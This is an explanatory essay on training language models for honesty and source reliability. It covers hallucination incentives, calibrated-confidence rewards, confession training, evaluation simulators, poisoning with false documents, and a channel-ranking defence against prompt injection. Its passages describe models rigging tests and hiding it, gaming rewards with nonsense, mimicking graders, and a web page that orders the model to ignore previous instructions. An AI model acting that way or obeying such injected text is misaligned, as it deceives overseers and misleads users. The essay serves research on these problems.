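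The model is then less sure of both the true statement and the false one. If each answer's error is measured as its squared distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, the total error falls from 0.29 to 0.245. If ibuprofen had been harmless, it would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.845. The total falls by 0.045 either way, so the repair makes the model a little more accurate overall even if nobody knows the truth about ibuprofen. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved more generally that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set has a lower total error whatever the facts turn out to be.

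The penalty misses much larger errors. A model that gives the true claim 0.1 and its negation 0.9 receives no penalty, although its squared errors add up to 1.62. A model that gives 0.5 to every claim and every negation is useless, but it also receives no penalty.

Developers could also reward agreement between repeated runs, but this can hide mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each. On 80 of them, it gives the right answer in eight runs out of ten. On the other 20, it gives the same wrong answer in six runs and the right one in four. Its average accuracy is 72%. If training rewards the model for matching its own most common answer until it always does so, accuracy rises to 80%. But before training, repeating the questions would have shown that the model's answers varied more on the 20 it usually got wrong. After training, it answers every question the same way each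 time, so a confidence measure based on repeated runs, like the one Yona and colleagues use, gives the wrong answers a score of 1.0.

A consistency check can instead leave the network alone and act only when the model answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the program kept the first answer. Otherwise it recorded that the model had declined. The results were as follows (the error rates come from subtracting one published score from another, so rounding may put them a point out):

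| | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and one third in Claude Opus 4.5, but it also removed some right answers from every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was still wrong in more than a third of the answers it gave, presumably because it had often made the same mistake twice.

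This experiment involved no training, but a developer could use the check in training by rewarding the model for saying "I don't know" whenever its two answers disagree. That seems better than rewarding agreement, because the model would learn to report its inconsistency rather than suppress it. It still wouldn't correct mistakes that the model repeats every time.

### Why grading rewards guessing

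Most tests give a model no marks for admitting it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a large part of why models make things up. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. To write only true sentences, a model would have to be able to tell true ones from false ones, and some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to make up at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could still teach it to say "I don't know", so *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about the research, denies that hallucinations are inevitable.

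Hallucinations persist, on this account, because of how people grade models. A typical test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Of the ten influential tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under the instructions for the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing some invented facts. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. On a typical test, guessing a date at random would still score better on average than admitting ignorance, because the guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

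Some school exams deal with this by taking marks off for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L. An answer that has probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making.

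The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA depends on how wrong answers are graded. o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it declined most of the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but deducting more than about 0.08 points per wrong answer reverses the order. GPT-5-mini doesn't seem to have known less. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 21.8% to 20.2%.

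They recommend stating the penalty in the question itself, since no single threshold suits every purpose. For example, inventing the load limit of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. With stated penalties, the four leading models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they did worse than a program that always answered "I don't know" would have.

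That result also shows a risk of moving the penalty from the test into the training reward. If most of a model's answers lose more points than they gain, training may most easily raise the reward by making the model decline every question. Yona and colleagues' simulation showed that a cautious model can withhold many right answers. Developers might do better to start with a small penalty and raise it as the model learns which of its answers are doubtful.

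Kalai and colleagues write mostly about tests, which affect training indirectly because developers choose data, methods and models partly by test results. Human raters influence training more directly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn that preference. If so, better public tests would correct only part of the problem.

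### Paying for accurate confidence

A model that either answers or declines can't tell the patient whether an answer is 76% or 99% likely to be right. To train for more detailed reports, developers can have the model state a probability with each answer and charge it the *Brier score*:

cost = (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

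Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the model's internal state reflects this. If the model outputs a confidence of 0.7, its penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it outputs a confidence of 1, the penalty is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.30. In general, when the chance of being right is p, a confidence of r gives an average penalty of p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is lowest when r equals p.

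The main difficulty with penalizing insincerity in training is that nobody can directly observe what a model believes. The score avoids this problem because the developer only has to find out afterwards which answers were right. Over many answers, sincere reports receive the lowest penalty.

Charging the Brier score and nothing else would have an absurd result. A model could answer "Tuesday" to every question about warfarin, report 0% confidence and pay nothing at all. Kalai and colleagues object to calibration error as a measure of hallucination on the same grounds, since a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. Developers can avoid this by combining the score with a point for being right:

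reward = correctness − (stated probability − correctness)².

Damani and colleagues proposed training models with a reward of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). A model that reports p accurately earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns an average of 0.49 if the model reports 0.7 and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. An answer with a 20% chance earns an average of at most 0.04. The model therefore does best by giving the most likely answer and reporting its probability accurately.

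This depends on the weight of the Brier term. If the term counts double, an answer with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average, even if the model reports that chance accurately. "Tuesday" at 0% confidence earns 0, so training would once again favour deliberate nonsense over an honest best guess.

Even with equal weights, the reward never encourages a model to decline, because p² is never negative. A random birthday reported at 1 in 365 still earns very slightly more than "I don't know". Few users would want such an answer, but it would do little harm if they saw the number. The greater danger is that they see the answer without the number. DeVilling describes a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 questions, gets exactly 35 of them right, and writes "The answer is X" every time. The reward would not penalize this mismatch, so developers would also have to train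 the model's wording to match its confidence.

### A separate reward for confessions

Using a single reward for both a model's conduct and its honesty about that conduct can also make the two conflict. Suppose a model earns 1 point for code that passes its tests and loses 2 if it admits that it rigged the tests. A model that rigs them scores −1 if it admits it and 1 if it says nothing and nobody notices, so the penalty meant to discourage cheating teaches the model to conceal it.

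Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove this conflict when they trained GPT-5 to confess. The model first responds to a request as usual, and a separate message then asks it for a report. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the report covers how well the model followed its instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was unsure about. A grader scores the report only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the original response. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that the researchers trained on confessions 25% of the time and on the tasks themselves the rest of the time.

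Under this arrangement, a model that rigs the tests and admits it earns 1 point for the code and another for the confession. If it denies the rigging and the grader detects the lie, it earns only the point for the code. An honest report therefore scores highest, whatever the model has done. In the combined formula, sincerity competed with everything else in one total, whereas here it has its own output and score. The separation is incomplete because both rewards change the same parameters.

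A confession helps the people who monitor the model, but it doesn't by itself stop the misconduct. It also helps them only if the grader could recognise an honest confession during training, because a grader that overlooked the rigged tests would have given full marks to a denial. The researchers assume that admitting a fault is usually easier for a model than inventing a convincing cover-up, and their results support this best for flagrant misbehaviour.

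Gaps in what a grader can detect might also explain why the models didn't learn to admit to inventing facts. Yona and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any internal sign for the models to report. The two explanations call for different remedies.

### When the grader does not know the truth

The rewards for abstaining, accurate confidence and confession all require a person or program that has the right answer. But people would most like an honest AI for questions they can't answer themselves. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of training a model to report honestly on matters its developers cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically.

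Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report that a player was offside and the referee calls offside, his call is honest but not truthful. Rewarding truth can still encourage honesty. If an infallible video review checks every decision after the match and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one, he does best by making the call he thinks is most likely to be right.

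This is a fairly weak notion of honesty. A model that states the most likely birthday without qualification counts as honest even if it has almost no confidence in the date, while Kalai and colleagues would call the same answer a hallucination. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that asking for the model's degree of confidence would require a different definition, but the difficulty they describe arises even under this weak one.

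Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty, and developers train a model to reproduce the labels. The engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, which occurs in 20 of the programs. A model that honestly reports the bug matches 980 labels, while one that predicts the engineer's conclusions matches all 1,000. Training therefore favours the second model, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*. They prove that if the grader makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that does as well as possible under all conditions will be an evaluation simulator. Random slips are less harmful, because a model can't learn to reproduce them.

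A chatbot that answers questions about drugs could face the same situation. If its graders use a reference book that wrongly states that paracetamol never affects warfarin, the chatbot is rewarded more for agreeing with the book than for being right. The graders could correct the book once they discovered the error, but the chatbot might be the only one able to tell them about it.

Training only on questions that the grader is sure to get right may not be enough. If the engineer labels all 1,000 programs correctly, the honest model and the simulator both match every label and earn the same rewards. They give different answers later, on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. In their main theorem, Friedl and colleagues prove that even with correct labels, training may produce the simulator, provided that training depends only on the model's behaviour and does not favour any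 one of the models that perform equally well.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but honesty remains possible. Actual training methods reach some solutions more easily than others, though it is hard to say whether this favors honesty or simulation. A simulator has to learn how the grader thinks as well as what the code does, but a network pretrained on human writing has already learned a great deal about what people tend to conclude. The proofs also concern ideal agents that adapt perfectly to any change in their circumstances, and they assume that the model and its developers think about the world in the same terms. Dropping the second assumption would probably make the problem worse.

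Feedback from inside the network could help, since the theorem covers only training based on behaviour. A developer could use a probe to estimate whether the network represents a bug, and penalise the model when its report disagrees with that estimate. Friedl and colleagues hope that others will test methods like this. The obvious risk is that changing the activity that the probe reads will be easier than changing the report. The penalty would then fall without any change in the report, and the probe would stop working.

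### Whether such training would make a model care about truth

DeVilling accuses chatbots of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A liar has to track the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter cares only about the impression he makes. On this view, a chatbot can bullshit without having intentions. Raters reward answers that seem helpful and confident, so training shapes the chatbot's assertions by their effect on an audience rather than the evidence for them. In one of DeVilling's examples, from October 2024, a model with no access to a clock stated the time in Tokyo to the minute, then took it back when the user asked how it could know.

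This overgeneralizes about how developers train models. Raters do notice some falsehoods and mark them down, and programs that check sums or code reward only right answers. If systems become indifferent to truth because their rewards ignore it, then rewards that depend on truth should make them less indifferent, and DeVilling calls for such rewards.

The evaluation simulator shows why the remedy might fail. Even if its grader rewarded only true answers throughout training, the simulator still ends up following the grader's opinion. Similarly, two pupils with an excellent teacher can get identical marks even if one writes what she believes and the other writes what she thinks the teacher believes. Only a question that the teacher gets wrong would distinguish them.

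A concern for truth, like trust, could be genuine even if training produced it, as long as it responds to evidence. If a trained model cared about the truth and its developers gave it good evidence that its graders' reference book was wrong about paracetamol, it should follow the evidence, even when it expected to lose marks.

A model should also be careful without being told to. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A patient asking about the pill in her hand won't mention that a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that holds back only when the prompt includes a penalty has learned exam technique, which is useful but much less than concern for whether the patient comes to harm.

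Someone who cares about the truth also tries to find it out. The combined Brier reward encourages this, because a search that raised the chance of a right answer from 70% to 95% would raise the average reward from 0.49 to about 0.90. But a model trained only to decline when unsure might learn to say "I don't know" even when it could search for the answer, particularly if searching were penalized.

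A model that passed tests like these would have a stable, general tendency to find out what is true and report it accurately. Pritchard could not use its behaviour to argue that it is indifferent to truth, and would have to rely on his view that such systems understand nothing.

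## Training costs for authenticity and source reliability

A model that aims for the truth can still pick up falsehoods from what it reads. Unlike ordinary training, the combined cost formula would penalise a model for believing forged or unreliable documents, through its terms for inauthenticity and reliance on poor sources.

### Why forged and careful documents count equally

The pretraining formula has no term for a text's origin or its truth. Suppose the training data contains a hospital leaflet that calls taking ibuprofen with warfarin "dangerous" and a forged leaflet, under the same hospital's name, that calls it "safe". If the network gives the two words the same probability, the forgery affects the parameters as strongly as the real leaflet does. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with human readers, who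 adjust to a text's source.

Repetition does make a difference. If the data contains three copies of the real leaflet and ten of the forgery, the total training loss is lowest when the network gives "safe" a probability of 10/13, or 77%.

A network can do better when the text surrounding conflicting claims differs. It may learn that "safe" tends to appear on sellers' pages and "dangerous" in hospital leaflets, and developers can then fine-tune it to answer as the leaflets do. This doesn't help against a good forgery, because the forger has copied the surrounding text too.

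In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly, the models chose the planted answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. Direct questions can also fail to reveal damage. After training on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires, models still claimed that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer repeated the posts' inflated number of arrests.

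### Authenticity and reliability

A document is authentic if it really comes from where it claims to, whether or not that source is usually right. A drug company may issue an authentic press release that wrongly calls its painkiller safe to take with warfarin, and a forger may put a hospital's name on an accurate warning about ibuprofen.

How much to believe a document depends on both its authenticity and its source's reliability. Suppose a page under a hospital's name has a 90% chance of being genuine, the hospital's information is accurate 95% of the time, and forgeries are accurate 20% of the time. The chance that the page is accurate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 88%. If the page is only 50% likely to be genuine, that chance falls to about 58%, even though the hospital is just as reliable.

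Anyone who keeps records of sources' reliability also has to check authenticity first. A false press release should count against a company only if the company wrote it.

### Signed provenance records

A publisher can make forgeries easier to detect by attaching a signed provenance record, which states who made a document, when, and perhaps how they edited it. Camera makers and news organisations use an industry standard called C2PA for this, mostly for images and video, but the method works for any file.

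The publisher's software first reduces the document and its record to a number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the text. It then transforms the hash with a private key that only the publisher has. Anyone can undo the transformation with the matching public key and check that the result equals the document's hash.

A example with small numbers shows how RSA, a common signature method, works. A hospital publishes 33 and 3 as its public key and keeps 7 as its private key. If its leaflet has a hash of 4, the hospital calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16, as the signature. A reader calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the leaflet's hash. If someone changes "dangerous" to "safe", the hash becomes, say, 5, and no longer matches. A forger would need the 7 to sign the altered leaflet. He could work it out here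 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time.

A valid signature shows that someone with the hospital's private key signed exactly this text. It doesn't show that the text is true or that the key hasn't been stolen. The reader also needs to know that the public key belongs to the hospital, and usually learns this from another organisation's certificate, so the reader still has to trust testimony to some extent. A missing record shows very little, because most documents never had one and copying text to a new page usually removes it.

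The simplest way to use these records in training is to filter pages. A developer could drop any page that bears the hospital's name but has an invalid signature, or has no signature when the hospital is known to sign everything. But dropping every unsigned page would discard nearly everything people have written.

Developers could also train a model to judge authenticity by altering half of a set of signed documents, asking the model how likely each one is to be genuine, and using the Brier score as the penalty. A program can mark the answers by checking the signatures, so nobody has to know whether the documents are true. But a model that sees only the text will learn to rely on signs such as clumsy wording, which better forgers avoid. It seems safer to have the program check signatures while the model is in use, and to train the model to respect the result. Training would then penalize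 the model whenever it attributed a page to the hospital after that page had failed the check.

A developer could also sign its real offers to a model. The signatures would protect the model from impostors, but not from the developer, who runs the program that reports whether a signature is valid.

### Whether models learn which sources to believe

Ordinary training alone might teach a network something about reliability, because statements from a reliable source help predict other text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using facts about 4,000 famous people and a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

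They replaced people's names with meaningless aliases such as "xyz". Some training documents were definitions, which linked an alias to a name, and others were questions and answers about the alias. Each definition carried one of two tags, random strings of six characters that stood for two sources. Training had two stages:

- In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag were always right. If one linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers described "xyz" as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag were always wrong, so if one linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers about "abc" did not fit Socrates.
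- In the second stage, the model saw only definitions, for new aliases and new people. Some had the reliable tag and some the unreliable one, but all of them were now right. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases.

The model did better on aliases introduced with the reliable tag. The second stage contained no questions, so it did not reward this preference, and the model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. It had apparently learned in the first stage to make more use of definitions with the reliable tag. The difference was small when the questions resembled those in training, and larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias.

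The preference disappeared when each tag was right half the time. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model learned the reliable tag's rare mistakes more than the unreliable tag's rare truths. Worryingly, it did this even though the training answers contradicted those mistakes.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they used toy data and have no settled explanation for their results. One hypothesis, which their measurements partly support, is that the first stage leaves the network in a state where learning a definition with the reliable tag also improves its answers to related questions. The effect weakened when each training update used more examples, and it depended on the word order of the definitions. In the direct test, definitions with a brand-new tag did even better than those with the reliable one, which the researchers could not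 explain. Definitions with the reliable tag did better when the researchers merged the two stages.

Results with more realistic documents are less encouraging. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on thousands of invented articles and textbook passages that supported false claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The model came to believe the claims about equally whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones, or none.

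The researchers also put a warning at the top of every document saying that the document was false. This reduced the model's belief in absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity, but made little or no difference to plausible ones. The model easily recognised the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

The two experiments may be compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained their model on data in which one tag was consistently right and the other consistently wrong. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, and nothing in that training showed the model that heeding a warning would improve its predictions. If that explains the difference, developers can't assume that a model will discount a poor source just because it can recognise one. They would have to train it to do so, using sources whose accuracy is evident elsewhere in the data.

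### Source labels in training and retrieval

Gao and colleagues gave models more information about sources by putting each document's web address before its text during the first 90% of pretraining. They left the addresses out of the last 10% so that the models would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on a set of standard tests after 160 billion tokens as an ordinary one did after 240 billion.

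Replacing each address with a random code worked just as well, so the labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together, and the network doesn't need to recognise a respected name. Gao and colleagues leave open the possibility that it still learns from the documents themselves which groups are useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that addresses sped up training, while scores for a document's educational quality made no noticeable difference. Scores for accuracy might do better, but someone would have to produce them.

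A developer who had such scores could apply them directly, by multiplying the cost of each document by a weight:

cost = weight of the source × −ln p(the token that actually came next).

Suppose all ten pages that call the combination safe come from a painkiller seller and have a weight of 0.2 each, while the three hospital leaflets have a weight of 1 each. The training loss is then lowest when the network gives "safe" a probability of 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, instead of 77%. But with this weighting, the model also learns less about what sellers say and may be worse at answering a patient who has read it. Labels avoid this by keeping the text at full weight and recording its source.

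But anyone can type a label into a prompt, and it can change how well a model answers. When Gao and colleagues put the web address of a trivia site before some common-sense questions, their model got 60.9% right. With the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, it got 53.6%. Invented addresses could raise scores too.

Developers can also apply credibility weights during retrieval, when a system searches for documents and puts them in the model's prompt. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes two existing methods. In credibility-aware generation, each document comes with a credibility signal, and the more credible passage dominates the answer. RobustRAG processes groups of passages separately, then combines the results. If four groups support "dangerous" and one contains the seller's page, the combined answer is still "dangerous". The method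 can guarantee a minimum answer quality, but only if the number of corrupted passages stays below a limit.

Simply asking a model to rate its documents first seems to help little. In a preliminary experiment, *ConflictScore* (2026) tried this with gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) borrows a distinction that may help explain the small gain. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, for example about newspapers or social media, while reputed credibility comes from what third parties report. A model rating an unfamiliar page by itself has to rely mostly on presumed credibility.

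### Estimating claims and sources together

A developer who doesn't know the sources' reputations can try to estimate their reliability from the documents. *Truth discovery* methods assume that reliable sources tend to make true claims. A program guesses how reliable each source is, uses those guesses to score how likely each claim is to be true, uses the scores to revise the guesses, and repeats.

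Suppose three sources answer four questions as follows, and the hospital is right every time:

| | Hospital | Pharmacy | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin? | No | No | Yes |
| Can regular paracetamol strengthen warfarin? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does vitamin K weaken warfarin? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Days off warfarin before an operation | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In a simple version, an answer's score is the share of the total weight held by the sources that support it, and a source's new weight is the average score of its answers. All three sources start with equal weights. In the first round, the hospital's answers score 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so its weight becomes 0.58. The pharmacy's weight becomes 0.50 and the seller's 0.42.

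In the second round, "No" on ibuprofen scores (0.58 + 0.50)/1.50, or 0.72. The three answers about the operation, which were tied, now score 0.39 for five days, 0.33 for three and 0.28 for one. The new weights are 0.63, 0.53 and 0.38, which rank the sources correctly even though nobody told the program which source was reliable.

If the pharmacy copies the seller's answer about the operation, the wrong answer, "one day", scores 0.67 in the first round and 0.65 in the second, which is enough to beat the correct one. More rounds don't help, because the hospital and the pharmacy now have equally good records and the seller's support always puts the wrong answer ahead. The result is worse if the pharmacy copies all of the seller's answers. After two rounds, the hospital's weight is 0.44, while the pharmacy and the seller have 0.81 each, although they are right only about vitamin K.

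Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of a similar danger in their own result. A network that learns to trust whatever agrees with the rest of its data could come to trust a popular conspiracy theory.

A program can try to detect copying. Two independent pharmacists will often give the same right answer, but they are unlikely to make the same strange mistake, so shared mistakes suggest that one copied from the other. This method works only if the program can identify which answers are mistakes.

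### The circularity argument

Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, argues that this difficulty is general. He is writing about AI systems that detect misinformation, but the argument applies equally to labels for training:

1. To know that an item labelled as misinformation really is misinformation, developers must know that the process that selected it was reliable.
2. To know that the process was reliable, they must know that the items it selected really are misinformation.
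3. They have no independent access to either.
4. So they cannot easily know either.

One reply is to defer to expert consensus. Williams objects that someone then has to choose which consensus to follow, and that this is not much easier than finding the truth. Experts are rarely unanimous, and when they do agree, some may have accepted a position for practical purposes despite their doubts. The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed 30 scientific facts that he thinks will never be overturned, such as that the Sun is a star, but few political arguments depend on facts like these.

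A better reply denies the third premise for at least some questions. People can check whether a program runs, whether a sum is right, or how much patients bleed on a combination of drugs without first deciding which website to believe. A few such checks can also correct the ratings of sources on other questions. If a clinical trial settles the ibuprofen question in the case where the pharmacy copies everything, "No" scores 1 whoever says it, and the hospital then has the highest weight of the three sources. The copied errors still score higher on the other two disputed questions, because the two mediocre sources have more combined weight than the hospital. If a second trial settles the paracetamol question, the hospital's answer about the operation overtakes the copied one in the third round.

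Developers read about trials in journals, which are sources too, as Williams could reply. But other laboratories can repeat a trial, and their results don't depend on the websites in dispute. Williams also concludes only that developers cannot *easily* know, which allows that they could know with effort.

Later outcomes provide further checks. If a source predicts that a regulator will approve a drug by June, anyone can see in July whether it did. These checks arrive late, too late to have helped Semmelweis. They can also mislead if the claims that get checked differ from the ones that matter. A seller may be right about 50 delivery dates in a row and still be wrong about bleeding, where it has a motive to mislead. So the questions used for checking should resemble the ones that users will ask.

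Williams prefers to rely on many human intermediaries, such as journalists, researchers and campaign groups, who challenge one another. AI would be one more participant, and no single process would be the judge. This would probably expose mistakes that would persist in a single list of reliable sources, but a developer would still have to decide how much weight to give the seller in the meantime.

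### Composable trust

Shkolnikov's method ranks the channels through which text arrives instead of estimating how reliable each source is. From most to least trusted, the channels are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and web results. Lower-ranked text may inform an answer but may not override higher-ranked text. The rank depends only on the channel, so a forged web page that claims to come from a hospital is still ranked as a web result.

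The method leaves the language model unchanged and surrounds it with three things:

- An ordinary program, the monitor, decides which task the model performs and whether the system takes any outside action, such as sending a message. The task comes from the highest-ranked channel. Anything made from several inputs takes the rank of the lowest one, and an action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it rank high enough.
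- The model rewrites each lower-ranked text as plain statements of fact, without commands. Shkolnikov calls this passivation. It proceeds from the more trusted channels to the less trusted, so the model can compare each text with what it has already accepted.
- The system puts each text in a block marked with its rank and a random code that an outsider cannot guess. The prompt tells the model to follow the higher-ranked document when sources conflict and to name the source of anything that comes only from the web.

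In one example, the operator wants a summary about the Sydney Opera House, including whether it offers guided tours. The retrieved document doesn't mention tours. A web page does, but it also contains a command to ignore all previous instructions and print a particular phrase. The system removes the command, keeps the fact, and answers that there are tours "according to a web source".

Shkolnikov proves that lower-ranked text cannot change the task or authorise an action. Because the number of rank combinations is finite, a program could check them. It checked 8,729 configurations and found no violation, and a further argument extends the result to longer chains of inputs. The proof assumes that the operator has labelled the channels correctly and that nobody has tampered with the monitor. It does not cover the text of the answer, and in one failure a user's message got the system to write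 a haiku instead of a summary.

For the text there are only measurements, made with a Gemma 4 model of 26 billion parameters:

| | Model alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted injected instructions | 27% | 94% |
| Kept out planted false facts | 67% | 82% |
| Followed the higher-ranked source in a conflict | 52% | 100% |
| Credited a web-only fact to the web | 0% | 92% |
| Completed ordinary tasks well | 77% | 73% |

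Resistance to injected instructions was 87% when another AI system adapted its attacks to the defence. The samples are small, with 40 conflicts, 25 tests of attribution and 30 ordinary tasks, and the improvement on planted facts could be due to chance. The model's 0% for attribution without the defence means little, because it received all the text joined together with no sign of where each part came from.

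The perfect score on conflicts shows that the model followed the ranking, not that its answers were right. If a hospital's retrieved document is ten years out of date and a web page has the current advice, the method favours the old document. The method also uses one ranking for both authority and credibility. This works well for authority, since no web page should be able to make a hospital's chatbot send messages. It is crude for credibility, because a national health agency's website gets the same rank as a painkiller seller's. An operator can add ranks to separate them, but would have to decide which sites deserve the higher one.

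### Who chooses the labels

The operator declares the ranking in Shkolnikov's system, but in training the developer would choose the weights, perhaps with help from fact-checkers, who have their own interests and funders. *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* describes how social media platforms began to fund fact-checking organisations while bodies such as the International Fact-Checking Network wrote the field's rules. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, notes that fact-checking often takes place within partisan or state-aligned structures, and that authoritarian states increasingly adopt it for their own ends. A model trained on a government's labels might learn to detect disagreement with the government rather than falsehood.

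Even honestly assigned labels can be unfair to sources that few people have checked. Williams points out that general standards for good research can exclude communities that do careful work but can't afford the equipment those standards require. Relying on signed records could similarly exclude a small clinic that has no software for signing its leaflets. Failing to distinguish less common sources may also hurt the model. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most common web addresses and marked the rest "unknown", the labels helped less.

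Suppose a developer estimates reliability as (right + 1)/(checked + 2), a standard correction for small samples, and excludes any source below 0.9. A large hospital that was right in 188 of 200 checks scores 0.94. A small clinic that was right in all three of its checks scores 0.80, so the developer excludes it, and nobody then has much reason to check it again. Five more checks would barely change the hospital's score, but if the clinic passed five more, its score would rise to 0.90 and the developer would include it again.

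## What follows for systems that inform people

Even a chatbot trained with all of these penalties would make mistakes, so the patient would still need to know when to rely on it. Anyone who builds a system that answers questions, summarises news or gives advice therefore has to help people trust it about as much as it deserves.

### A framework from Google DeepMind

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research set out what a trustworthy system of this kind would need. They focus mainly on future agents that look for information without constant supervision and change what people know. They don't try to settle whether such agents have beliefs. In their view, an agent that reliably behaves honestly serves the same function as an honest person, whatever its internal state. Pritchard would call that reliability,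 but the framework can be useful whichever term we use.

An agent first needs *demonstrable competence*. Besides knowing facts, it should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse. It should be able to explain why experts disagree, and recognise when a question is settled even though a few people dispute it loudly. It should also keep its knowledge current. If it learns of a new pope, for example, it should update its answers about the Catholic Church's views. When it gets information from other agents, it should check the whole chain it came through and warn the user about a broken signature. Marchal and colleagues want people to agree on a standard for each field before anyone deploys such agents widely.

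*Falsifiability* means that an agent states its claims so that others can prove them wrong. When asked, it should give its evidence, the tools it used, how it chose its sources, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and what would change its conclusion. A chatbot that advises against ibuprofen might add that the advice assumes the patient still takes warfarin. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Marchal and colleagues hope that interpretability research will eventually let auditors check those reasons, though they admit that the methods may not work on the largest models.

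The third requirement is *epistemically virtuous behaviour*, which means avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of one's knowledge, and revising beliefs when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues think that current agents pursue accuracy only as a means to other goals. For example, a model may check that a citation exists because training rewarded real citations, but not look for other evidence against its answer. They suggest penalising an agent that reaches its goal by misleading a person or another agent.

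The rest of the framework concerns the agent's surroundings. *Provenance systems* would extend signed records from documents to agents. An agent would carry credentials that identify its owner and model version, and a log would show what it asked other agents and what they answered. If two agents disagreed, a third could inspect the logs. Marchal and colleagues concede that these records show who produced something, not whether it is true, and that they could help governments or companies spy on people.

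*Knowledge sanctuaries* would be protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge. People would vet the contents, and libraries, universities and similar bodies would maintain the collections so that people could check AI systems against them as synthetic text spread.

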